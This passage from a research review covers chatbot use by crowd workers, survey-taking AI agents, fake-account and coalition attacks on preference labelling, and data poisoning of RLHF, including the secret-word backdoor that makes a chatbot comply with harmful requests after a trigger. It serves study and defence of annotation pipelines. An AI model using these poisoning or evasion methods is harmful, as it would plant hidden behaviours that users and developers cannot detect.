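In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones workers had written before ChatGPT existed, and ran it on 46 new summaries. It labelled 21 (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near-certainty. Keystroke logs gave these labels some support, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

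The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They again estimated that about a third used a chatbot. They then tried to discourage chatbot use among 720 more workers. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

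Of 31 workers who left strong evidence of chatbot use, such as an impossibly fast finish or traces of ChatGPT's website in the pasted text, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so their figure of a third was probably well above the average for crowd work in 2023. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that paid $1.25. In the summer of 2025 they recorded pasting, typing and switching between browser tabs, and looked for signs that a language model had helped with at least one written answer. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to, though the drop from four people to none could be chance.

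In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate in a larger sample from Prolific. They compared the keystrokes of 928 participants with the length of their answers, then checked by hand whether the flagged participants could have typed their text. About 9% of participants could not have, which means they had pasted it from a chatbot or another outside source.

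In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined workers' chats directly, whereas the researchers above inferred chatbot use from its traces. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, by time, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether each chat that overlapped with a submission had helped the worker complete it. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

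About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most of them used it rarely. The 21 heaviest users produced 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Without those 21 people, the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

The heavy users had little reason to stop, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 assisted submissions with recorded payment decisions in studies whose instructions prohibited AI. Researchers paid for all 60.

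The 1% figure could be too low, because about three quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

### AI agents that take surveys by themselves

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys without a person reading the questions or choosing the answers. It gives a language model an invented identity and a record of its earlier answers, and enters the replies at a human pace. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who are not reading. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every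 time.

Westwood also showed that someone could instruct the program to push a poll's result in a chosen direction. A preference dataset is a kind of poll about chatbot answers, so this is closer to data poisoning than anything the studies of ordinary cheating measured. But he ran the program on his own test surveys. He wrote that AI fraud was probably occurring but that nobody had measured its extent precisely.

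Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood conflated three different things: people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that stay on a platform for months posing as members. Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent of the third kind would need an account with a believable history and would have to evade checks that compare its behaviour and device with those of other members. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking his results. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

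The distinction is sound, but the barrier may be lower than they suggest. CloudResearch, which runs a rival panel, says an agent could get past its identity check only with a stolen identity or a compromised account, but AlgorithmWatch's reporters easily found people who offered verified accounts.

Attempts to count AI agents on real platforms have given conflicting results. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and ran an automatic check for agents. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else. The detected responses were poor, more like the output of old scripted bots than of a modern language model.

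Prolific paid for that work and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents in a trial and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. Missed agents are a bigger worry than false alarms. A detector that flags 1% of a large sample can wrongly flag at most 1% of it, but it could also miss agents unlike the five in the trial, most likely those built to evade detection.

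*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that the share of participants who failed a set of AI-detection tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If the tests catch every agent, and people online fail as rarely as people in a supervised room, the true share of agents would be about 4% on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But people at home are probably less attentive, so they may account for more of the failures than this estimate assumes.

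Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots had already entered one of their Prolific datasets, based on odd patterns in response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but maintained that such studies remain vulnerable.

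### Signs of coordination

None of these studies observed workers exchanging answers, but several found patterns that coordination could explain. The participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. In Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk group, 40.8% had neighbouring internet addresses, a possible sign that a few people ran many accounts. Strangers renting servers from the same company would produce the same pattern.

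Identical answers are equally ambiguous. In their first study, Veselovsky and colleagues collected 48 summaries and discarded two as duplicates. Two people don't write the same 100 words by chance, but one worker may have submitted a text twice, or two workers may have shared it.

With multiple-choice labels, even honest workers often give identical answers, so matching answers are weaker evidence of collusion. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a worker's careful judgment from a "cheap signal", such as a chatbot's answer, which takes almost no effort to get. Cheap signals can agree more closely than careful judgments do, even when the workers have never met.

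Groups of workers can target gold questions because developers reuse them, and workers who compare notes can notice which tasks recur. If a developer shows each worker a random ten of 50 gold questions, six workers who pool what they have seen will cover about 74% of the set on average. They can then answer those questions carefully and rush the rest, which makes their gold-question scores a poor measure of their other work. The surveys described here did not measure how often this happens.

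Much of the contact between workers is legitimate. Mechanical Turk workers review employers on a site called Turkopticon, which helps others avoid unfair ones. Some projects require workers to cooperate, and *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for assembling teams of workers whose skills complement one another.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measurements of chatbot use differ in where the researchers looked and what they counted:

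| Researchers and date of data | Sample | What counted as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | 46 summaries, Mechanical Turk | Classifier attributes the text to ChatGPT | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | 168 summaries, Prolific | The same | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | 49 survey takers, Mechanical Turk | Pasting, typing and answer patterns suggest AI help | 83.7% |
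| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | 50 survey takers, Prolific | The same | 8% |
| Asher and colleagues, 2025 | 928 participants, Prolific | Too few keystrokes for the text | About 9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–2026 | 712,930 submissions, Prolific | Chat history shows help with the study | 1.0% |

Fraud rates differ most between platforms. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, admitting only those with approval rates above 98%, yet the fraud rate on Mechanical Turk was ten times that on Prolific. Approval ratings are a poor screen on Mechanical Turk because researchers often approve whole batches unread. Many tasks pay so little that checking the work costs more than paying for it. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that the quality of human answers varied greatly between types of platform, an effect several times larger than that of AI agents or chatbot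 help.

Even within Prolific, much of the variation in measured chatbot use comes from the task. Sehgal and colleagues' 1% rate is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which presumably offered little to gain from using a chatbot, so it is compatible with rates of 9% in studies that require writing and a third in a summarising task. Chatbot use was more common, not less, in longer and better-paid studies, perhaps because it saves more effort there.

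The measured rate of fraud can depend heavily on how fraud is defined. In 2022, Webb and Tangney applied six criteria to 529 Mechanical Turk respondents and accepted fewer than 3% as human. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) criticised their conclusions in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik put the share of junk data at 5% to 10%, depending on the platform. His estimate describes what a careful researcher should expect, whereas Webb and Tangney collected raw data without the basic checks that other platforms build in.

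Companies that sell fraud detection tend to publish high figures. For example, slides by Theresa DeLuca of CloudResearch report that 18% to 32% of respondents on three unnamed platforms were "problematic or fraudulent", a category broad enough to include careless people.

Detectors miss some AI use and wrongly flag some honest participants. Veselovsky and colleagues tried a commercial detector on ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT, and it recognised six. False alarms matter most where cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 participants are AI agents and a test wrongly flags 2.4% of humans, it will flag about 24 honest people and at most ten agents, so a developer who removed everyone flagged would remove mostly honest contributors.

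Self-reports tend to undercount AI use. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. A method that hides individual answers raised the estimate to only 14%. Of those surveyed, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these weekly users resembled the workers who donated their histories, about 43% of the sample would have used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The donors may have done more studies than the average worker, which would explain part of the gap.

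### From surveys to safety labels

Chatbot use should be more tempting in safety annotation than in an average survey, because the tasks are longer and many require writing. Chatbots can also make judgments of taste and harm. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% included AI content in a subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation, and about half involved a choice, a rating or another fixed format. Choosing the less harmful of two answers is both subjective and fixed in format. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would not examine such a choice.

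Chatbots' safety training may partly protect red-team writing from automation. Westwood's program refused to endorse two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, and the agents that Xu and Malkin tested often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys not meant for them. A mainstream chatbot may also refuse a worker's request for new attacks. It is probably less likely to refuse to judge which of two answers is safer, because that is an ordinary request.

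Developers can also screen contributors more closely than survey researchers do. In the July 2020 survey on Mechanical Turk, by the broadest measure, about 35% of all responses were low quality, but only about 10% were among workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks. Bai and colleagues went further by reading their busiest workers' conversations. The Mechanical Turk rates are probably far too high for a pool vetted like that, but they may be realistic for an open pool that pays per task.

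Honest disagreement makes gold questions unreliable in safety work, and it also limits checks that compare workers with one another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts from published research. Although the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots, the workers still disagreed more on texts that other people or language models also found ambiguous. A developer who treated disagreement as a sign of cheating would therefore remove the most labels from the most ambiguous texts.

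Fraud rates measured in surveys are hard to apply to annotation datasets, mainly because a survey taker usually answers once, while an annotator may submit hundreds of items. Suppose that 5% of Anthropic's red team of 324, or 16 people, had used a chatbot to write all their attacks. They would have supplied about 26% of the attacks if all 16 were among the busiest 50 workers, who wrote about 80% of the total, but about 1% if none were.

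## What can be proved about fake identities, coalitions and corrupted labels

Unlike measured fraud rates, mathematical results do not depend on the platform, the task or the year, but each holds only under its stated assumptions. Most results about preference data assume that the developer can count contributors, or at least cap the share of labels that dishonest ones supply, and a Sybil attacker undermines both assumptions.

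### Why accounts cannot show that they have different owners

Douceur's 2002 proof concerns computers whose only contact is through messages. It assumes, in the defenders' favor, that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. A participant can try to find out whether two accounts have different owners by asking a trusted agency, testing the accounts directly, or relying on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur showed that without the agency, neither testing nor vouching is enough.

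A test can show that two accounts have different owners only if it requires them to do something together that one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ten times that participant's computing power can pass as ten participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same computer to pass it for any number of accounts, one after another. Similarly, if a developer requires every contributor to label live at noon on Monday, one person might manage two or three accounts, but that person could manage many more if each account may choose its own hour.

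Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs four existing members to vouch for them, any four dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker can exploit members who run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker can approach 25 separate groups of four and gain an identity from each. Douceur concluded that a defence would require participants to have nearly equal resources and tests to be coordinated across the whole system, and that no large system can meet these conditions.

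Douceur's result rules out a guarantee against Sybil attacks, but a method could still catch most duplicate accounts. The result also doesn't apply to systems with a trusted agency, such as an annotation company that checks passports. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. The agency must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. The traded accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated show why this is difficult, because each account can belong to one verified person while a stranger does the labelling. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to provide one certificate per person online.

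### Rules that make extra accounts pointless

A developer who can't stop people from opening several accounts might look for a rule under which extra accounts gain them nothing. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof. The usual definition is stricter than strategyproofness because it requires that participants gain nothing by reporting under several names, as well as nothing by misreporting their preferences.

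In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) use majority voting between two options to show that a strategyproof rule can still be manipulated with fake accounts. Majority voting is strategyproof because nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. But if one voter wants A and two want B, the lone voter can open two more accounts and win three votes to two. Averages and medians of ratings are also vulnerable to fake accounts, because anyone with enough of them can move the result almost anywhere.

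The best false-name-proof rule for two options is very weak. If all the votes go to one option, that option wins. Otherwise, the winner is chosen by coin toss. Extra accounts don't help an attacker because a single dissenting vote is enough to force the coin toss, but for the same reason most honest votes have no effect. If 100 people choose the safe answer and one person chooses the harmful one, each answer has an even chance of winning. With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random and applies the two-option rule to them.

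Deterministic voting rules do no better. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) considers rules that are false-name-proof and never leave a voter better off not voting. Such a rule must ignore who cast which vote. If voters may hold any preferences, it therefore cannot also treat the options alike. For example, if two voters want opposite outcomes, a rule that ignored both the voters' names and the options' names would have no basis for picking a winner.

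Using extra names can be profitable even when participants spend their own money. In one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, Bob bids $100 for a pair of items that Alice values at $80. Under a standard auction design, each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won, so Bob gets both items for $80. But if Alice uses two names and bids $80 for one item under each, her bids total $160 and beat Bob's. Either bid could have been as low as $20 and still won, so she pays $40 in total for items that Bob valued more.

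These negative results assume that extra accounts are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008), each extra vote costs an amount c, measured against a value of 1 for getting the preferred outcome. When both options have votes, the best rule gives the leading option A this chance of winning:

P(A wins) = ½ + c × (votes for A − votes for B), up to a maximum of 1

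If an extra vote costs c = 0.15 and A leads by five votes to three, A wins with probability 0.8. One more vote for A would raise that probability by 0.15, which equals the vote's cost, so nobody profits from cheating. As the number of voters grows, narrow results become rarer, and the probability that this rule selects the majority's choice approaches 1.

This result does not hold against coalitions. Suppose the honest vote is tied at two each and A's two supporters each add one vote. A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each supporter gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists coalitions, but it responds much less to votes. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time, even in a very large electorate.

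In paid annotation, the cost of an extra account can be negative, because every account earns money. Marta, who ran six of the 20 accounts in the earlier example, would want more even if her labels had no effect on the model. For a saboteur, changing the model's behaviour may be worth far more than a traded account costs, which would put c close to zero.

Conitzer and Yokoo also describe a way to check only some identities. If 60 accounts vote for A and 50 for B, the organiser asks 51 of A's supporters for proof of identity, removes any who do not respond, and counts again. A person behind several of those accounts can verify only one. The method needs an agency that can check documents, and it does not stop collusion, because colluders who are real, separate people pass the check. It also suits elections better than preference data, because an election organiser can ignore false accounts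 on the losing side, whereas a reward model learns from the margin as well as the winner.

### How far a coalition moves the reward gap

The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to calculate how much a coalition's labels change a reward model's scores. Suppose that, for a certain kind of request, 75% of honest raters prefer the safe answer to the harmful one. The reward model fits a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, between the two answers' scores. If a coalition that always chooses the harmful answer supplies 10% of all labels, the safe answer's share falls to 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%, and the gap falls to ln(0.675/0.325), or about 0.73. The harmful answer scores higher than the safe one only when the coalition supplies more than a third of the labels.

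More generally, if a share h of honest raters prefers the safe answer, the coalition must supply more than 1 − 1/(2h) of the labels to reverse the gap. This threshold depends heavily on how far honest people agree:

| Honest raters who prefer the safe answer | Gap with no coalition | Gap with a 10% coalition | Gap with a 20% coalition | Coalition share that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.24 | 9% |
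| 75% | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 33% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.45 | 0.94 | 44% |

Coalitions are therefore most dangerous on contested questions, where a biased group also looks most like honest dissent.

Majority voting on each pair does not raise the threshold. If three randomly chosen accounts label every pair and the developer keeps the majority label, the gap in the 75% case rises to 1.69 without the coalition and 1.11 with a 10% coalition, but it still reverses once the coalition holds more than a third of the accounts.

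A few people can hold a third of the accounts. In a pool of 100 equally busy people, five saboteurs with ten accounts each would hold 50 of the 145 accounts, just over a third. An identity check that limited them to one account each would cut their share to 5%, and the gap would then be 0.91.

Attackers who write their own prompts don't have to outvote anyone. Suppose they contribute 100 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs, and all 100 contain an odd phrase that no honest contributor uses. They supply only 0.1% of the dataset but every label on prompts with that phrase. If all those labels favour the harmful answer, the formula has no finite solution, and the fitted gap keeps growing in the attackers' favour until training ends or a penalty on extreme scores stops it. A real reward model may carry over its general preference for safe answers to the new phrase, which would work against the attackers,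 so the number of planted pairs they need has to be found by experiment.

### When raters gain by exaggerating

The coalition above simply votes for what it wants. Ordinary raters who care how the chatbot turns out can also have reasons to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for raters whose preferences are weighted sums of known features of an answer. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs of answers and may label them as if they had different weights.

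Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples to show that two existing RLHF methods for raters with different tastes are not strategyproof. One method maximises the raters' average benefit, and the other protects the worst-off rater. In one example, two raters judge two answers, and one rater cares only about detail while the other cares only about caution. Answer A scores ½ on each feature, while answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. But if the rater who likes detail pretends to dislike caution just as much, her reported value for A drops to 0. The reported totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B, so B wins and her real benefit rises from ½ to ¾.

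They also prove that a single strategic rater can make the first of these methods choose an answer that is almost worthless to everyone. The rater demands a feature that nobody cares about, including herself, because an answer she slightly prefers has a lot of it. Their construction requires the honest raters' preferences to be so weak that all of them together weigh about as much as hers. The theorem therefore describes what can happen in an unfavorable case and does not estimate what one annotator could do to a commercial chatbot.

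Making the system fully strategyproof can also reduce its total benefit to raters. With k raters, any strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the possible total benefit, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. When there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, a deterministic rule is strategyproof only if it follows one fixed voter or only ever chooses from at most two of the options. With ten raters, a rule that follows one of them could choose an answer that she loves and the other nine find useless, even when another answer would have pleased all ten almost as much.

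Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves raters a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results. It fits separate weights for each rater, takes the median weight on every feature, and chooses the chatbot behaviour that does best under cautious assumptions about the uncertainty in those medians. Suppose five raters' weights on caution are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater claims 500 instead, the average rises from 3 to 102 but the median stays at 3.

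Raters reveal their weights only through noisy choices, so the protection is approximate. Apart from some constants and logarithms, the most that a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater. Four times as many labels halve this limit. The bound on how far the chatbot falls short of the best possible one has two parts:

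shortfall ≤ (a constant) × √(d/k) + (a constant) × k√(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the left-hand term but enlarges the right-hand one. To double the number of raters without increasing the right-hand term, a developer needs four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total. This requirement does not suit pools like Anthropic's 2022 red team, where most workers contributed little. The proof also requires that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently. That condition would fail if, for instance, more detailed answers about chemicals were always more dangerous.

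Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask when ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, comes close to a strategyproof rule (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that tastes are weighted sums of features. They also assume that the chatbot will face the same mix of prompts as in training. Under these conditions, the trained model benefits or harms each person as if it answered every prompt by copying the choice of one of that prompt's labellers, picked at random. Its effect on people therefore depends only on the share of labels that each answer received, as in the reward-gap example.

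A rater can still gain by exaggerating when her honest choices are noisy. A rater with a mild preference for cautious answers might honestly choose them 75% of the time. If she chooses them every time, she pulls the model further in her direction. A rater who already chooses the same way every time cannot exaggerate any further. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible distance between pooled RLHF and a fully strategyproof rule shrinks with e^(−m), where m is the gap, in Bradley-Terry points, on the comparison that the rater finds closest. This factor is about 0.33 for a rater who picks her favourite 75% of the time on that comparison, and about 0.01 for one who picks it 99% of the time.

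Manipulation therefore becomes small when every rater is decisive about every prompt, but the bound weakens if even one rater is nearly undecided about one prompt. Raters can disagree with each other, but each must be consistent, and some of the annotators Ghafouri and colleagues studied were inconsistent.

Neither set of guarantees covers coalitions or duplicate accounts. Both compare what one rater gains by lying with what they gain by telling the truth, while everyone else's labels stay fixed. Two raters can still benefit by trading votes. If one cares mainly about medical answers and the other mainly about political answers, each can vote the other's way on the subject they care less about, and both end up with a chatbot they like better.

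Duplicate accounts defeat the median because anyone who holds more than half of the accounts can set every median weight. They also defeat the rule of copying a random labeller. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the designer fixes each labeller's chance of selection before seeing any reports, but extra accounts raise that chance. Conitzer and Yokoo say this is why picking a random voter to decide is not false-name-proof. In a pool of 15 people, Marta's six accounts would give her 30% of the draws, compared with an equal share of under 7%.

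Strategyproofness also offers limited protection against sabotage. It means that raters do best by reporting what they want, so a saboteur who wants the chatbot to give harmful answers can report that truthfully. The mechanisms in these theorems also give cheats who want only their pay no reason to label carefully. Peer prediction is designed to give them one by tying each contributor's score to how informative their answers are.

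### How many corrupted pairs an attack needs

Research on data poisoning studies how far a given amount of bad data can move the trained model, whatever the motive behind it. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika et al., 2025) analyses an attacker who adds preference pairs to an honest dataset to produce a particular target model. At that target, the honest pairs still pull the model back towards what honest people prefer. The planted pairs must cancel this pull exactly, or training will not stop there. One of the paper's constructions does this with many copies of a single crafted pair. The number of copies is the strength of the honest pull divided by the most that one copy can contribute.

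Each honest pair counteracts the planted ones, so the number of planted pairs has to grow in proportion to the dataset. If an attack needs 200 planted pairs among 10,000 honest ones, a similar attack on a million honest pairs would need about 20,000. The larger dataset protects a developer only if no contributor can submit that many pairs. A contributor can get around a per-account cap by opening extra accounts, and without a cap, a few busy workers can supply most of the data.

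The scaling also depends on honest data opposing the change the attacker wants. If that change applies only to prompts with a secret phrase, honest pairs contain no such prompts, so in a model with a separate weight for the phrase, they don't affect that weight. The attacker then has to overcome only the penalty on large weights, and a bigger honest dataset does not increase the number of planted pairs needed.

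*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses label flips in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose the chatbot currently gives the recorded winner of a pair an 88% chance of being preferred. The correct label pushes the chatbot towards that answer with a weight of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If an attacker flips the label, it pushes the chatbot the other way with a weight of 0.88. The total change is 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, whatever the starting percentage. The actual shift in the training signal is this total multiplied by the difference between the two answers' features and by β, a setting that controls how strongly DPO ties the chatbot to its starting version.

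An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. The task is to find existing pairs whose shifts add up to the opposite of the honest data's pull at the target. With features scaled to a length of at most 1, no flip shifts the training signal by more than 2β, which gives a minimum:

number of flips ≥ (strength of the honest pull at the target) / 2β

If the pull is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The attacker can only flip pairs already in the dataset, so many more flips may be necessary, and sometimes no set of flips works. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. For some targets, the analysis can also be used to prove that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed.

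Such a certificate is of little use against contributors who write prompts, because they can add comparisons that the original dataset lacked. The calculation is also exact only for models with fixed features. A large language model's features change as it trains, so the effect of flipping a label changes too.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) turned their earlier analysis into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They score each pair by how much a flip would shift the training signal, then remove the K pairs with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version identifies which labels are false. Swapping the winner and the loser leaves a pair's score unchanged, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which pairs the defence removes.

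The guarantee limits the distance between the training signal and that of ordinary DPO on clean data. With N pairs and at most K flips, this distance is at most the sum of two errors. Removing honest pairs causes an error of at most 4βK/N, even if nobody attacks. Flips among the remaining pairs add at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest score left after trimming.

Trimming therefore helps most when a few pairs have much higher scores than the rest. Suppose all 10,000 pairs in a dataset had the maximum score of 2β, with β at 0.1. Without trimming, 500 flips could shift the training signal by up to 0.010. After trimming 500 pairs, 500 flips among the remaining 9,500 could shift it by up to 0.0105, so the developer would have lost data without reducing the possible shift. In experiments on three public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, Yang and colleagues found that full removal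 helped most when the attacker concentrated on high-scoring pairs.

In safety data, a high-scoring pair may well contain one answer that fully complies with a dangerous request and one that refuses. Such pairs are probably among the most useful examples for teaching a model to refuse, so removing them could do more harm than the average error suggests.

The defence needs an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels, and duplicate accounts make that limit hard to set. Suppose 1,000 accounts each supply 100 labels, and the developer sets K = 500 because they expect at most five saboteurs with one account each. If each saboteur runs 20 of the accounts, together they can flip 10,000 labels, or 10% of the dataset. The guarantee also excludes newly written pairs. Contributors who write their own pairs can affect which pairs score highest, and therefore which ones the developer removes.

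### Learning when most contributors are unreliable

The coalition in the reward-gap example wins once it supplies enough labels. But two older results show that a developer can sometimes learn the truth even when most contributors are dishonest, if it has a little data it knows is good.

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar consider workers who rate items produced by other workers. Some workers are reliable, and the rest may do anything, including coordinate. A manager personally rates a few items and wants to select nearly all the good items and few bad ones. The paper proves that this is possible even if reliable workers are a minority, and that neither the manager's workload nor each worker's has to grow with the size of the project.

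Each worker has to rate more items as the share of reliable workers, α, shrinks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of ratings per worker is proportional to 1/α³. If 100 honest people share a pool with 100 dishonest accounts, α is one half. If the attacker opens 800 more accounts, α drops to a tenth and each worker has to rate 125 times as many items. The theorem allows for a dishonest majority of any fixed size, but an attacker with free accounts can keep enlarging that majority. If attackers also submit bad items, good items become rarer and the manager's workload increases too.

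The manager's ratings must also be the standard for what counts as "good". Reliable workers are those whose ratings broadly follow the manager's, so an honest group with a different view of harm would count as unreliable. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own workers, so this could affect many people in safety annotation.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) extends the idea to general learning problems. If only a fifth of the data is honest, attackers can fill the rest with four invented datasets, each as large and consistent as the real one. No algorithm can identify the genuine dataset from the data alone, but an algorithm can return a short list of answers that includes at least one close to the truth. A small trusted sample is then enough to pick the right one. For preference data, this might mean fitting several candidate reward models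 and comparing them on pairs labelled by the developer's own staff.

The list of candidate reward models may have to grow as the honest share falls, so an attacker with more accounts can create more plausible alternatives for the developer to rule out. A larger difficulty is that the trusted sample can only test behaviour it contains. If a candidate prefers safe answers on ordinary prompts but harmful ones after a secret phrase, it would score as well as a clean model on the staff's pairs unless the phrase happened to appear in them.

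## Experiments that poison preference and red-team data

Because the theory is exact only for simplified models, researchers since 2023 have corrupted preference datasets, trained models on them and measured how much of the planted behaviour the models learned. Reward models were easy to corrupt, sometimes with one false pair in 200. Chatbots trained with those reward models were harder to corrupt, and in the best-known experiment the attacker needed one false pair in 20. Other experiments succeeded with a far smaller share, depending on the training method, the attacker's goal and how much of the dataset the attacker could see. In all of these experiments the researchers themselves acted as the attacker, and they trained models with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

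### A secret word in Anthropic's data

Most later work builds on the secret-word attack by Rando and Tramèr. A single annotator adds a secret word ("SUDO" in most of the tests) to the end of harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the safer one. The goal is a universal backdoor, where the word makes the finished chatbot comply with harmful requests on any subject. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower targets, such as making a model speak badly of one company.

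Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator by altering the red-team part of Anthropic's public dataset, because hiring a crowd would have cost too much. They picked response pairs at random, added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels. The smallest attack changed 212 of the about 42,500 pairs (0.5%), and the largest changed 4,253 (10%).

Rando and Tramèr then trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model. First, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate the preferred answers. Next, they trained a copy of this model as a reward model on the poisoned pairs. Finally, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model.

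The reward model gave way almost at once. The table shows how often it gave the higher score to the answer that Anthropic's workers had judged safer:

| Pairs poisoned | 7B model, ordinary prompts | 7B model, prompts with the secret word | 13B model, prompts with the secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
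| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

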